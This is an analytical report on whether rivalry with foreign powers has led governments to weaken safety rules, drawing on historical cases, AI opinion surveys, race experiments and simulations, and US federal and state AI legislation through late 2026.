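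Pillard describes the FCC's reasons for the exemption as the benefits of 5G, such as self-driving cars, and the time and cost of reviews. China is not among these reasons. An agency that already wanted fewer rules could have written the same order without a foreign rival, and the wireless industry had commercial reasons to ask for such an order. Talk of a race may have made the order easier to defend in public.

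The court upheld other parts of the March order. It let the FCC reduce the tribes' role in reviewing larger towers, which the law firm Perkins Coie's *DC Circuit Delivers Setback to FCC's 5G Network Deployment Efforts* (2019) described as a partial victory for the industry. In 2020, another appeals court upheld most of the September order on local governments.

The industry says the surviving changes worked. *2025 Annual Survey Highlights* (2025), from CTIA, the main lobby group for American wireless companies, credits the FCC's rules with 110 per cent growth in small cells since 2018. But it compares the number of small cells before and after the orders, a period in which companies were building 5G networks anyway, and does not compare this growth with growth in places where the rules did not change. Most of the growth also came after the court had restored the federal reviews.

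Companies built far fewer small cells than the FCC had expected. *Wireless Infrastructure By the Numbers* (2026), from WIA, a trade association for companies that build wireless networks, counts 198,100 outdoor small cells at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the 800,000 the FCC had expected. WIA's *Wireless Infrastructure Stats from 2024* gives 197,850 a year earlier, so the total rose by only 250 in 2025. WIA counts another 830,350 indoor units, but these are inside stadiums and offices and seldom need a new pole or any digging. *A Look at Cell Towers* (2025), on the telecoms blog POTs and PANs, says the industry once promised a million small cells, one in every neighbourhood.

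According to Light Reading's *US cell towers and small cells by the numbers*, WIA blamed the slow construction of 2020 to 2022 mainly on the pandemic, which changed where people used their phones. WIA is a trade association with a strong incentive to blame regulation, so its explanation is good evidence that the reviews were not the main obstacle.

Americans adopted 5G anyway. RCR Wireless' *Cellular by the numbers* (2025) reports that they had more than 259 million 5G devices by the end of 2024, nearly half of all wireless connections. More than 14 million homes now get their internet through wireless networks. The big carriers relied heavily on frequencies that travel far enough to work from existing towers, which reduced the need for small cells. The FCC had removed a safeguard to speed up small-cell construction, but 5G adoption did not depend much on that construction.

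### COVID-19 vaccines

Russia invoked its rivalry with the United States by naming its Covid-19 vaccine Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite that surprised Americans in 1957. Kirill Dmitriev, whose state investment fund financed the vaccine, had compared it to the satellite. Russia registered the vaccine on 11 August 2020, after trials in 76 people and before any phase 3 trial, the final test in which researchers compare thousands of vaccinated people with others who received a placebo. Russia had changed its rules that spring so that it could register medicines for the pandemic faster.

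China acted even earlier, but for a smaller group. On 25 June 2020 its Central Military Commission approved a vaccine for the armed forces that the company CanSino had developed with military scientists. This vaccine too had not yet gone through phase 3 trials. National prestige may explain the hurry, but so may the army's wish to keep its soldiers healthy. In July Beijing made two other vaccines available to medical staff and other essential workers.

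The United States was also in a hurry, and Trump wanted a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. But on 6 October the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a requirement that would make this practically impossible. The agency would not authorise a vaccine until at least half of the trial's participants had been followed for two months after their last dose. The White House had held up the rule for about two weeks, and Trump called it a "political hit job", a complaint about the election rather than about Russia or China. When Russia announced that it had registered a vaccine, his health secretary, Alex Azar, had replied that the aim was to have a safe and effective vaccine, not to be first.

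The government saved time by paying for factories and ordering hundreds of millions of doses while the trials were still running, so companies could deliver vaccines as soon as the FDA authorized them. If a vaccine had failed its trials, taxpayers would have lost money, but nobody would have received an untested product.

Russia got little practical benefit from registering early. It registered Sputnik V four months before the FDA authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine, but Moscow began mass vaccination on 5 December, only nine days before the United States. By the start of July 2021, about one in six Russians had received a first dose, compared with more than half of Americans. Early registration cannot be the only reason, because factories had trouble making Sputnik's second dose and many Russians distrusted official medicine before the pandemic. But it can hardly have reassured them, and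 polls that winter found that most Russians did not want the vaccine.

Sputnik V seems to have worked. Its developers reported 91.6 per cent efficacy in February 2021, although outside scientists questioned the data. CanSino's vaccine proved only about 58 per cent effective against symptomatic illness. Neither result shows whether early approval was wise, because officials could not have known the results when they approved the vaccines. A government that repeatedly skips phase 3 trials will eventually give a useless or harmful vaccine to millions of healthy people.

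Caution also had a downside. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked but did not apply for authorisation until 20 November, once it had enough follow-up data. More than a thousand Americans a day were dying of COVID-19, and some of them might have lived if vaccination had started eleven days earlier. But people also had to be willing to take the vaccine. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they would take one fell from 72 per cent in May to 51 per cent in September, then recovered to 60 per cent by late November. The trial results probably account for much of the recovery, but people had reason to believe those results only because the companies had completed the trials.

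### Why some rules held

For all four technologies, some officials wanted to move faster than other people thought safe or sensible. The outcome depended largely on who had the power to stop them.

| Decision | Who wanted speed | Who else could stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeder reactor permit, 1956 | The AEC | The courts, if the AEC broke the law | The permit stood |
| Supersonic airliner funding, 1971 | The White House | Congress | The funding ended |
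| Small-cell exemption, 2018 | The FCC | The courts, if the FCC broke the law | The exemption fell |
| Sputnik V, 2020 | The Russian government | Nobody outside the government | Early registration |
| US vaccines, 2020 | The White House | The FDA | The follow-up rule stood |

The AEC's outside advisers had the expertise to see the problem with the breeder reactor but could not refuse the permit. The FDA's scientists could, in practice, refuse to approve a vaccine, though this power was less secure than it looks because the president could have dismissed the agency's head. Doing so a month before an election would have confirmed the public's suspicions. The White House would also have struggled to find a willing applicant, because nine vaccine companies had promised in September not to seek approval until phase 3 trials showed that their vaccines were safe and effective.

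Courts have protected rules less reliably than the 5G case suggests. In 1961 the law left the Supreme Court little to enforce beyond the AEC's own judgement. By 1971, and again in 2019, judges could enforce statutes that required agencies to consider the environment and historic places, but they reviewed only whether the agency had followed the law and given good reasons. The FCC could have tried again with a better explanation or a narrower exemption. Courts are also slow. The small-cell case took well over a year, and a company could have put up many towers in that time.

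It also mattered whether voters could see the harm. People in Oklahoma City heard the sonic booms, and every taxpayer was paying for the plane. The danger from a reactor was a small chance of a disaster at some unknown date, while the start of construction was easy to publicize. Walker and Wellock say that the AEC found "tangible signs of progress" more compelling than "ethereal" safety issues. A public that sees the harm also needs a way to object. An editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1971) quoted the New York Times as saying that the Russians could continue with the supersonic "toy" because they could ignore their public opinion.

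These explanations fit the cases, but with so few cases, other explanations fit too. The rules that held came after the reactor permit, when Americans had become more suspicious of their government, and that change might account for the difference. The rivals also differed, since France was an ally and losing an airliner market to it was less frightening than losing the Cold War to the Soviet Union.

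### The bias in famous races

Famous races are a biased sample, because people remember a race more easily if someone cut corners or had an accident. Suppose that countries competed over 100 technologies and weakened a rule for 20 of them. If historians wrote about half of those 20 and a tenth of the other 80, readers would know of ten races in which rivalry weakened a rule and eight in which it didn't. They would conclude that rivalry weakens rules in 56 per cent of races, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Famous races could also understate how often rivalry weakens rules, if agencies often do so too quietly for anyone to notice.

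Separating rivalry from other causes requires examples of technologies without a foreign rival, rather than more races, and governments have loosened rules for those technologies too. In 1986, for example, Congress protected the makers of childhood vaccines from most lawsuits because the cost of the lawsuits was driving them out of the market. The reasoning was close to that of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, but rivalry with the Soviet Union was not a factor. If the insurance problem alone could persuade Congress in 1986, it might have been enough in 1957.

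Milner and Solstad reduce this bias by tracking technologies whether or not anyone described their development as a race. A similar test for safety rules would start from a complete list, such as every new product that American regulators had to approve over several decades. Researchers would first record which products had a serious foreign competitor, and only then look at how long each approval took and which tests the regulator dropped.

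## Surveys, experiments and simulated races

Researchers can't observe the Cold War without the Soviet Union, but they can run controlled experiments on attitudes to AI. Telling a randomly chosen half of a survey's respondents about Chinese competition in AI would be a good way to measure how much such news lowers support for AI rules. No published study appears to have done this.

### What reading about a rival does

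The closest experiment, from 2019, is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The American respondents all read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, assigned at random. One quoted a National Security Council official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking.

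Respondents then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both statements. The article about staying ahead of China had little effect on their answers. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent.

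That result may be due to chance, because the Hawking article gave the same warning and had little effect. With three articles and two statements, there were six comparisons. If these were independent and no article had any effect, at least one comparison would pass the usual 5 per cent test about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had read about the arms race, so there was no unexposed group to compare them with. Neither statement was about domestic rules on AI products.

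An earlier experiment varied the conduct of other countries, but it concerned autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter recalls that a majority of Americans in her 2013 survey opposed such weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of her question with more context. Answers depended heavily on details such as whether the weapons would protect troops and how well they worked, according to *Autonomous Weapons in the News* (2016), a summary by CNAS, the think tank where Horowitz was a fellow. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes him as saying that if adversaries already had the technology, people's moral "qualms go away".

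Horowitz's finding supports the claim that rivalry weakens caution, at least for weapons. It may not hold for uses such as hospital software, which doesn't threaten people directly when an enemy has it. And people who want their country to develop a weapon may still want the army to test it thoroughly.

### What the missing experiment would need

In a proper test, one group would read only a description of a particular AI product, such as software that reads chest scans, and a particular rule, such as a hospital trial before approval. A second group would also read that Chinese hospitals already use similar software, and a third that Canadian hospitals do. The third group matters because people may want to catch up with any country that is ahead, whether or not they see it as a rival.

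Respondents should then answer one question on whether to keep the trial and another on whether the government should pay hospitals to adopt the software, because a single question about "moving faster" would mix up the two effects. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support from 50 to 45 per cent would require nearly 1,600 people in each group, or about 4,700 in each country.

Running the study in China too would be practical. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about military AI. Ministers, regulators and legislative staff would be harder to recruit, but their answers would matter more.

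### Regulation against speed in American polls

Polls usually ask everyone the same question, so they can show what people prefer when they think about China but not whether thinking about China changed their minds. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead over China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose stricter rules. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted it than opposed it. In March 2025 a majority of voters also preferred stricter rules, even if these made American companies less competitive globally.

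Most voters answering the April question wanted stricter rules, even though they were told to accept the main premise of the race argument, that rules could make the country lose its lead. But "stricter rules" is vague, and a voter who supports them in general may object to a particular rule that delays a cancer test. In the 2025 poll, a majority also supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress.

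Other surveys find that Americans care about leading in AI, though the figures depend on the question. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent consider it extremely or very important that their country lead the world in developing AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that more than half consider US leadership crucial, and that people more familiar with AI applications attach more importance to it.

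*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll in which more people supported AI safeguards than thought it important to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants AI companies to respect copyright, commissioned the poll. The poll also compared the popularity of the two goals, which is weaker evidence than making people choose between them.

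Pew Research Center found that three times as many Americans say China is ahead in developing AI as say the United States is, although many are unsure. If most voters still want stricter rules, any weakening of American regulation due to rivalry probably comes through officials and lobbyists rather than public demand.

Public opinion has had limited influence on federal policy so far. Most voters wanted stricter rules in March 2025, but the testing in Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary. Voters may have more influence over what companies build near their homes. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 21 per cent supported building new data centres in their area and 49 per cent opposed it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

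### Seven countries compared

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of proposals with randomly chosen features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their choices. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

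Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal roughly 60 per cent of the time. A substantial minority chose the innovation proposal, but it was also a form of regulation, so choosing it didn't mean wanting no rules.

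| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 2,012 | 2,036 |
| Average support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | 5.40 | 5.59 |
| Safety or innovation | Safety, by one of the widest margins | Safety, but not statistically significant |
| Government or technology firms | Government | Government, by the widest margin |
| National or international rules | No clear preference | National |

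Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did not vary foreign competition, so it can't show how rivalry affects these preferences. However, Americans were among the keenest on safety and Chinese respondents among the least keen, even though their countries face the same rivalry. Indians also had only a modest preference for safety, although India is not one of the two main rivals. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on economic growth, an explanation that fits these results better than rivalry does.

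Respondents preferred safety about as strongly for warfare as for workplaces, even though the introduction to the warfare questions mentioned battlefield advantage. This seems to conflict with Horowitz's finding, but these respondents were not told that an enemy already had the weapons.

People with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others. Senior officials tend to come from this group, so surveys of the general public may overstate how cautious governments want to be. The Chinese results need extra care because people there may hesitate to criticise official priorities. Chinese respondents also rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, so their score of 5.59 does not show that they want regulation more than Americans do.

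### A race in the laboratory

The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also had human players. The 338 online participants played in pairs as competing companies and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but it raised the chance that the company would lose everything if it won. The company ahead at the end won 100 points. If a winner had made only unsafe choices, its chance of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

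People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that they would. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The size of the prize helps to explain why players took such risks. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 per cent. A player who makes one unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe has a 90 per cent chance of winning the whole prize and a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. That player would score about 99 points on average, compared with 59 if both players are always safe and share the prize.

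The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had just made one. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. This resembles the stag hunt, a game in which each side is careful only if it expects the other to be.

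The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players who had just played safe against a safe rival, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two main models (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that those further behind were slightly less likely to choose unsafe development again. The researchers also caution that one round's choice may not have caused the next, since both depend on what happened earlier in the game.

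Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether having one makes people less careful. Testing that would require some participants to develop the technology alone, with the same payments and risks. The companies also had no nationality, and 44 per cent of the participants were South African. Earlier experiments on contests, which the paper reviews, do suggest that people take more risks when the winner takes a larger share of the prize. The pressure to take risks should therefore be weaker in adoption, where coming second is less of a disadvantage.

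### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. They compete to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The paper covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The players included students, academics, and staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

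The three people who ran the games recalled how often players behaved in certain ways:

| Behaviour | How often |
|---|---|
| A team delays deployment because of an imminent safety concern | Never |
| At least one team campaigns for AI safety | Almost every game |
| Governments race by funding, backing or buying from companies | Most games |
| Teams agree to slow down or develop the AI jointly | A few games |
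| A team breaks such an agreement | Usually, where there is one |

No team delayed deployment, even though the organisers offered this choice in almost every game and many players already worried about AI risks. Some teams paused development earlier, and those games often ended better. But teams often reach the final technology on the last turn, when waiting may mean never deploying it. A real government would still be there the following year, and its leaders would have to live with a disaster that is decided by a dice roll in the game.

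The rules also make broken agreements more likely, because after teams sign a treaty, the organiser may secretly ask each one whether it will comply or try to cheat. Real governments can also cheat, but they aren't routinely asked to make that choice.

Regulation in these games was usually weak because governments reacted too slowly, not because they waived rules to beat a rival. Players in government roles often dealt with the problems of the previous generation of AI while companies built the next one. This delay could happen without foreign competition.

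Players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, and often behaved more predictably. But most players came from Europe and North America, so this mainly shows how Westerners imagine the Chinese government.

The frequencies in the table are impressions rather than counts. The organisers kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games, and the same three people designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper. They also excluded games with a more detailed set of government policies, introduced in 2023, although those games might have revealed more about regulation. Since every game included both governments, none can show what players would have done without a foreign rival. The organisers could find out by giving half of the groups a version with the same companies but only one government.

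## AI law in the United States since 2025

Since January 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have used the argument that the US must win the AI race with China to repeal federal AI rules and to try to stop states from enforcing their own. They have succeeded mainly where the president could act alone. Congress has refused to override state AI laws, and several states have passed new ones.

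### The repeal of Biden's order

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had required developers to share safety test results with the government. A note to the US Code, reproduced by CustomsMobile, lists the revocation as paragraph (ggg) of a Trump order, which makes it the 59th entry. Trump was undoing his predecessor's work on dozens of subjects, so he would probably have revoked the AI order even without a foreign rival.

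Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It makes "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy but names no other country. Officials had to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new aim. Where they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies buy and use AI.

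The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) argued that Biden's requirements would "stifle private sector innovation and threaten American technological leadership". The concern about leadership is a race argument, but the concern about innovation would be reason enough for a government that dislikes regulation to repeal them. The fact sheet also described the repeal as keeping a promise, which the Republican platform had made in July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1.

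### The Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in which Trump's advisers compare the contest to the space race and call it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, interpreted this as a race with China. But the plan's table of contents names China only once, in a heading about international bodies, and the passage on cutting red tape refers to keeping "global leadership".

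The plan makes recommendations and does not itself change any law. It asks the budget office to work with agencies to repeal federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, under an earlier Trump order on general deregulation. It also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden, and of its final orders and settlements with companies. The commission enforces consumer protection law, so setting aside its orders would loosen safeguards that already bind particular firms.

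The advisers consider slow adoption, especially in large organisations, a bigger obstacle than a shortage of AI tools. They blame the slow pace in health care partly on distrust of the technology, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Of these, only complex regulation is an argument for fewer rules. The plan therefore proposes national standards for AI in fields such as health care and energy, as well as regulatory sandboxes like the one run by Britain's financial regulator. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an online copy of the text, also calls for research into why AI systems behave as they do, because unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake. On these points Trump's advisers agree with Abiri that safety work can speed adoption.

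Rivalry affects adoption most directly through the plan's instructions to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Unlike hospitals, they are to compare their use of AI regularly with that of foreign competitors and adversaries, and adapt their adoption programmes to the results.

### The ten-year moratorium

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. They put the moratorium in the budget bill containing Trump's tax cuts, a bill the Senate could pass by a simple majority.

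The moratorium's supporters cited China. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* claimed that the provision "helps the U.S. beat China in the AI race" by encouraging investment and sparing firms from conflicting state laws. The committee made the same appeal in another document, then asked whether Americans wanted "the command-and-control policies of Europe". Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for the moratorium, said "we have to beat China", according to a report on longform.social. He thought the country had the brains and the money to do so, but also needed energy and the right regulatory structure. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead praised the bill because it "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

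Under the Senate's version, states that kept enforcing their AI laws risked losing federal grants for internet access. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans valued their own states' AI rules and others worried about the grants. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee argued that the states were the ones protecting children online and performers' names and voices, according to Virginia Business' *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

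Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain laws. But critics pointed out that it would still have affected any state rule that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and Blackburn abandoned the deal. Cruz withdrew the compromise and listed China among those who had "hated the moratorium", along with California's governor and a teachers' union leader, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, with Cruz in the majority. Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote against removal.

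The margin overstates the opposition, because senators had little reason to vote for a provision that was certain to lose. Cruz's failure to unite Republicans behind the provision, even after its duration was halved, is better evidence of its weakness. Senators also had reasons to object that were unrelated to AI policy, such as the grants. Still, supporters had made the China argument plainly to a Republican Senate, and domestic concerns outweighed it.

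### Pressure on the states by executive order

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but he can threaten to withhold federal funds from the state and sue it. The Action Plan had already recommended limiting AI-related funds for states with burdensome AI rules. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), researcher Vivek Chilukuri saw this recommendation as an attempt to get much the same effect as the failed moratorium.

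Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had to list the most burdensome laws, and states with those laws would lose part of their internet grants, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider giving certain grants only to states that passed no such laws or agreed not to enforce them while they received the money.

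The order describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", without naming China, and argues that companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. Its specific complaints are that 50 sets of rules make compliance difficult, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some laws reach beyond the state's borders. None of these complaints depends on competition with China. The only state law the order singles out is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump objected to on ideological grounds.

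The exceptions are also hard to explain by rivalry. Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, state governments' own use of AI and, for the most part, data centres. State restrictions on data centres could slow American AI companies more than a rule on biased hiring software would, so a government concerned only with the race with China would have tried to preempt those restrictions first. Voters' dislike of data centres is a more likely reason for the exception.

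The draft became the National Policy Framework of 20 March 2026. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the framework, unlike earlier White House documents on AI, explicitly calls for legislation from Congress. The White House wanted Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm DLA Piper (2026), which quotes these phrases, identifies differing state laws as the main concern. The framework also covers copyright, safeguards for children, and easier permits for data centres to generate their own power, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026). It is not legally binding, as another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), points out.

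### New laws in the states

States kept passing AI laws while the White House asked for preemption. By June 2026, California, New York and Illinois had safety laws for frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, opposed it at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lamont signed it about five months after Trump threatened to withhold grants from states with burdensome AI laws. The threat may still have led legislators in other states to drop bills, which would not appear in a list of laws that passed.

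All four states have Democratic governors, but support for state regulation extends beyond Democrats. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew his bill in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On 22 November 2026 the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress for a national framework that leaves states free to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

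### Testing powerful models before release

The federal government also became more cautious in one respect. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, is the order that Trump had refused to sign in May because he did not want to endanger the lead over China. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure for examining powerful models:

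1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, such as finding flaws in software.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers who choose to take part give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".
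4. The government and the developers choose partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order lets officials see a model up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, which comes before public release. Many accounts, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, count the 30 days back from public release instead, so officials may see a model sooner than those accounts suggest. But developers can decline to take part. The test for which models are covered is also narrow, and would exclude a model that gave patients dangerous advice but had no unusual hacking ability.

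By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said that such "government overreach" would harm free speech and innovation. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks that officials could use this supposedly voluntary scheme to gain more control over AI. Both are quoted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

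Lennett's comparison of the May draft with the final order found them nearly identical, apart from the final order's shorter period of access. The draft was also voluntary and ruled out licensing. Even if fear of losing the lead was Trump's only reason for cancelling the first signing, the race argument only delayed the order by twelve days and shortened voluntary access by up to 60 days.

National security concerns also helped produce the order. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) explains that the order aimed to reduce the cybersecurity risks of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The order promotes adoption for the same reason, by telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend their networks. Officials who fear foreign hackers may want both more testing and faster adoption.

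Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, also challenges the premise of the race argument. He points out that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for the past four years and largely caught up with the United States during that time. Strict rules and rapid progress can therefore coexist, but China might have caught up faster without the rules. Sheehan says that Chinese testing requirements initially delayed some products, and he attributes China's progress mainly to its researchers and large technology companies.

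### The FRONTIER Act

The most important federal bill combined new safety duties with preemption of state law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. It would have required large developers to explain publicly how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Penalties could have reached $1 million a day. In return, the bill would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use.

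Obernolte promised that the draft would keep the country ahead in AI, and Trahan promised that it would help the United States "set the global standard". Both used this race argument to support new federal duties for developers as well as limits on state laws. But Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn existing state safeguards from a minimum into a maximum. Fiefia later objected to the three-year period, calling it "a lifetime in AI".

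The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that leaves out most AI companies. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trump's June order gives the federal government no such power. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports.

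On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that changes this to floor preemption, so a company would have to meet the federal standard everywhere and any tougher standard in California or New York. The revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not published the full text, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

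### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House, against 173 Republican seats, and 56 Democratic seats out of 100 in the Senate. An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters gave AI and data centres a lot of weight in choosing a candidate. Crowell & Moring cites 56 per cent and adds that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

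These results show that AI had become a political issue, but the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together. A voter angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on safety tests. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the Democrats would probably have gained seats even without the issue.

The new majorities take office in January 2027, and Trump can veto what they pass. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than Democrats have. At a Washington panel on 1 December, Fiefia and the privacy advocate Alan Butler said they did not expect a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. The third speaker, CCIA's Matt Schruers, expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

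Change may come sooner in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office, which enforces state consumer law, in Texas, Ohio and three other states.

### Rules repealed and rules never passed

A government has become less cautious if it repeals a safeguard, but not necessarily if it fails to pass a new one. The table compares what the backers of each federal measure wanted with the situation in early December 2026.

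| Measure | What its backers sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | An end to compulsory sharing of test results | Done |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten years without enforcement of state AI laws | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and lost grants for states with burdensome laws | Signed, but Congress has passed no preemption law |
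| White House framework, March 2026 | Preemption by Congress | Not passed |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Voluntary testing of powerful models | Signed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Federal safety duties and limits on state laws | Not passed, and under revision |

The repeal of Biden's order is the clearest loss of an existing federal safeguard. The order required developers to share their test results until January 2025. There was no comparable federal scheme for the next sixteen months, and the one in place since then is voluntary. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary. Trump also withdrew Biden's worldwide limits on access to advanced chips, but those limits were meant to protect the American lead, so their withdrawal is a poor measure of change in safety regulation.

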